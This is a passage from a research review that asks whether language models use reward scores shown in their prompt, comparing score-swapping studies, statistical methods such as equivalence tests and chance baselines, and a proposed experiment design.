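Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReplayLens*, found a much stronger effect in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They showed it a history of 24 records, each naming one of four strategies for selecting data and the score it had earned. The model then chose a strategy for a new task. Swapping the scores between strategies changed about 81% of its choices, after a correction for random variation between calls. Moving the records to new positions, while keeping each strategy with its own score, changed none. In both the original and the swapped histories,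 GPT-6 Astra always chose the strategy with the highest average score, even when the strategies had meaningless names.

False scores also had lasting effects in another experiment, where GPT-6 Astra saw the results of eight trials of machine-learning methods, ran three more trials of its own, and then submitted a method. Its average final test score was 0.618 with the true history and 0.359 when the initial scores were swapped, even though its own three trials gave accurate results. With the swapped history, it did worse than a random search that tried three methods and submitted the one with the best recorded score, which got 0.443.

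Xu and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Astra 24 bugs to fix, with 12 candidate patches for each and the test results of four earlier attempts. Swapping those results changed its first choice of patch 60% of the time but its final choice only 17% of the time. The average score on hidden tests fell from 100% to 87.5%. In this task the model could read the code and apply patches before submitting one, which may be why the swapped results did less damage.

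The gene experiments are harder to explain this way. Claude couldn't reliably tell which genes were hits, yet it gained nothing from the results. The results may have been harder to use. GPT-6 Astra could choose again from the same four strategies, so it only had to compare averages, whereas Claude had to work out what the hits had in common and which untested genes shared it. Perhaps scores matter most when the model can't judge the attempts itself and can apply the scores directly to its next choice. That would fit most of these results, but testing it would require varying both conditions in one experiment.

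### Wording, room to improve and model size

Monea and colleagues gave feedback in words and told the model to use it to make better predictions. Kwon and colleagues' programming prompt showed numbers and gave no such instruction. Wording probably explains part of the disagreement, since flipped rewards did more harm in Kwon and colleagues' science simulation when they were given in words. But GPT-6 Astra followed numbers consistently, so numerical rewards don't hinder every model.

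The studies may also disagree because some tasks left more room for improvement than others. On Banking77, Llama started at 17.2% and reached 84.6% when Monea and colleagues filled its prompt with correct examples. Many of the programming problems may have been so easy or so hard that no reward could change the outcome. But a lack of room can't explain the result in the science simulation. The average score in Kwon and colleagues' fixed-memory runs was below −30, which left plenty of room to improve, yet flipping the numbers made no clear difference in the main experiment.

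A reward can also matter when performance barely improves. Monea and colleagues repeated their tests with the Naive method, which puts all recent episodes in the prompt. On Banking77, accuracy started at about 15% and ended at 18.4% with true feedback, 9.8% with inverted feedback and 3.4% with no feedback. True feedback therefore left accuracy 15 points higher than no feedback did, mostly because it prevented a decline. Someone who saw only the nearly flat curve for true feedback could conclude that the model was ignoring the feedback.

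The role of model size is uncertain. Kwon and colleagues tested no very large models, so their results may not apply to the strongest models. Monea and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models, up to 72 billion parameters, reached higher accuracy. But the prompts in those runs contained only successes, so the runs don't show that larger models make better use of a score.

Small models can respond to scores too. In a related test by Xu and colleagues, swapping scores changed about 25% of Qwen3-8B's choices and 12% to 33% of the choices made by three GPT-5.6 models. The test procedures differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Moving intact records changed 15% of Qwen3-8B's choices but at most 2% of the GPT models', so the stronger models may be better at ignoring position. Reasoning may matter as well as size. GPT-6 Astra could reason at length before each choice, while Qwen3.5-9B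 had almost no room to reason in Kwon and colleagues' main experiment.

### Best result so far or current result

Song and colleagues mainly plot the best result so far when they compare reward conditions, while Kwon and colleagues plot the current score. These measures can give different results. Suppose one model scores 60 on every attempt and another alternates between 20 and 100. Both average 60, but the second model's best result so far is 100.

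If setting every reward to zero made a model's attempts more alike, its best result could fall even though its average stayed the same. Both studies might then be right about what they measured. This is speculation, but researchers could easily check it by plotting the best and average results for every condition.

### When a missing difference is evidence of equality

An ordinary significance test checks whether a difference is too large to put down to chance. With noisy data, the result is usually not significant, even if the reward matters. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is large enough to matter, and looks for evidence against it. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would still be too small to matter. At the usual 5% level, the test succeeds if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −margin and +margin.

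Kwon and colleagues did not run such a test, but their published intervals show that their six comparisons of true rewards with random or removed ones would have passed only with margins of about 6 to 11 points. The MBPP+ comparison would need about 450 tasks instead of 40 to have an 80% chance of passing with a stricter margin of 3 points, assuming that random rewards really were as good as true ones.

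Kwon and colleagues only plot the total gain from memory, so the share that could come from the reward is also unknown. On MBPP+, their interval allows a loss of 9 points without the reward, which would be less than a quarter of a 40-point gain but half of an 18-point gain. In Monea and colleagues' runs with both successes and failures, removing the feedback eliminated 52% of the gain on Banking77 and 58% on CLINC150. When the losses are compared as shares of the total gain, the two studies' results clearly conflict only if the gain in Kwon and colleagues' experiment was large.

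A null result is more informative when its interval is narrow. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) describes a system in which a language model helps choose laboratory measurements and improve the program that predicts their results. Giving the model repeated feedback instead of asking it for one recommendation changed the quality of the predicted rankings by between −0.028 and +0.007. Another change to the system improved ranking quality by up to 0.056, so any benefit from repeated feedback was probably small in comparison. The researchers still wrote that their results "do not establish equivalence".

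### What chance alone would produce

In their fixed-memory experiment, Kwon and colleagues classed only 14 of the 147 improving task-model pairs as reward-sensitive. They don't compare this with the number expected by chance, which is much higher.

Suppose rewards had no effect and no two conditions had the same average. True, random and flipped rewards would then be equally likely to have the highest average of the three. If the memory helped so much that all three always beat the no-context baseline, true rewards would come first in a third of the improving pairs, or 49 of 147. If the memory had no effect either, all four conditions would be equally likely to come first. True rewards would then beat the baseline in half of all pairs and beat all three other conditions in a quarter, so half of the improving pairs, about 74, would count as reward-sensitive.

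The actual count of 14 is about six standard deviations below 49, so chance alone can't explain it. A helpful reward can't explain it either, because that would raise the count. The most likely explanation is that conditions often tied, since a tie for first place makes an improving pair reward-agnostic.

The meaning of the 14 pairs that true rewards won also depends on the number of ties. If 105 of the 147 pairs were ties, 42 had a clear winner, and true rewards won a third of those, as they would by chance. If 133 were ties, true rewards won every pair that had a winner. Kwon and colleagues do not report the number of ties, so the count cannot measure the reward's influence, which could range from no effect to deciding every pair that isn't a tie.

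The same reasoning applies to the growing memory on MBPP+, where half of the improving tasks were reward-sensitive. Memory clearly helped, so about a third would count as reward-sensitive by chance, or fewer with ties. With at most 40 tasks, half is only about two standard errors above a third, which is weak evidence that the reward had an effect.

### Why a model might ignore a false score

Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a model fails to read the reward or reads it and follows its own preferences anyway. The second may be sensible. Suppose a model reads a program and is 95% sure that it works, and assumes that scores are right 90% of the time. A score of 0 would lower the odds that the program works from 19 to 1 to about 2 to 1, so reusing it would still be a good bet. But if the model had been only 50% sure, the same score would have lowered its confidence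 to 10%. This model would therefore follow a true score on code that it didn't understand, even though it would reuse code that it understood despite a false score.

Several false scores together are even easier to detect. Suppose a model judges programs correctly 80% of the time and finds that eight of ten scores contradict its judgement. That pattern is 4,096 times as likely with reversed scores as with accurate ones. A capable enough model could notice this and read the scale backwards, so flipping the rewards would not change its performance. An unchanged curve could therefore come from a model that ignores the scores or from one that has worked out that they are reversed.

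The published experiments show little sign of this. Qwen3.5-9B had almost no room to reason about the scores, and GPT-6 Astra often followed swapped test results in its first choice of patch. But the objection still limits what a flat curve can prove on tasks where the model judges attempts well. Comparing true with removed rewards has the same limitation, because a true score adds little when the model can already identify the good attempts.

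Research on training, where rewards change the model's weights, gives another reason for caution. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that, in a study by Shao and colleagues, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points and correct rewards raised it by 29.1, while Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports one explanation, that such training brings out answers the Qwen model had already memorised. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), only correct rewards reliably improved that model on newly generated calculations, and inverted rewards made its performance collapse. But in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) obtained large gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems too, so memorised answers can't be the whole explanation. The gains depended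 on how far the model's original training had progressed. At one stage of that training, correct rewards raised OLMo-2's accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3, but at a slightly later stage random rewards raised it by 26.8. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so these gains must come from abilities the model already had and from cues in its prompts. Improvement under random rewards therefore doesn't show that a model is unable to learn from correct ones.

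### What a decisive test would need

A better test would use a target that the model can't guess. For example, a model could write short notices, which a program scores on five features: whether the notice contains a number, names a colour, ends with a question, includes the word "we" and is longer than 20 words. For each feature, the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether the program rewards its presence or its absence. The experimenter tells the model the features but not the results of the coin tosses. The score is the number of features that match the target, from 0 to 5. Without information from the scores, any model will average 2.5, however well it writes.

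This design also addresses the objection about distrust. Flipping a score of 4 turns it into 1, the score the notice would have received if every coin had landed the other way. A full set of flipped scores is therefore identical to the true scores for the opposite target, so the model has no evidence that they were flipped.

The memory should be the same in every condition, so that only the scores differ. It could hold ten notices: one with all five features, four that each lack a different one of the first four features, and the exact opposites of these five notices. Their true scores are always enough to identify the target. The table shows the average result for three simple models.

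| What the model does | True scores | Flipped scores | Random or removed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the scores | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Copies the notice with the top score | 4.3 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Works out the target from all ten scores | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |

The test also needs positive controls. If the prompt states the target, the model should score close to 5, which would confirm that it can write such notices. A short program that works out the target from the ten scores would confirm that the memory contains enough information. If the model then ignored the scores, the reason could not be a lack of writing skill or information.

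The experimenter should also flip the scores in steps, from none of the ten to all of them. If the model uses the scores, its results should fall from above 2.5 to below it as more scores are flipped. A consistent trend over many steps is harder to attribute to chance than one difference. Monea and colleagues ran one such step, with 10% of the feedback inverted.

With 400 runs per condition, the 90% interval for a model that ignored the scores would extend about 0.09 points on either side of its average. That is precise enough for an equivalence test with a margin of 0.25 points, which is a tenth of the 2.5 points a model could gain from the scores.

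The test should include the strongest current models, both with and without reasoning before they answer, alongside the small ones from earlier studies. Xu and colleagues have come closest to this test, using a strong model, a fixed history and swapped scores. But their model chose from a list of options, whereas Song and colleagues disagree with Kwon and colleagues about models that write each new attempt themselves.
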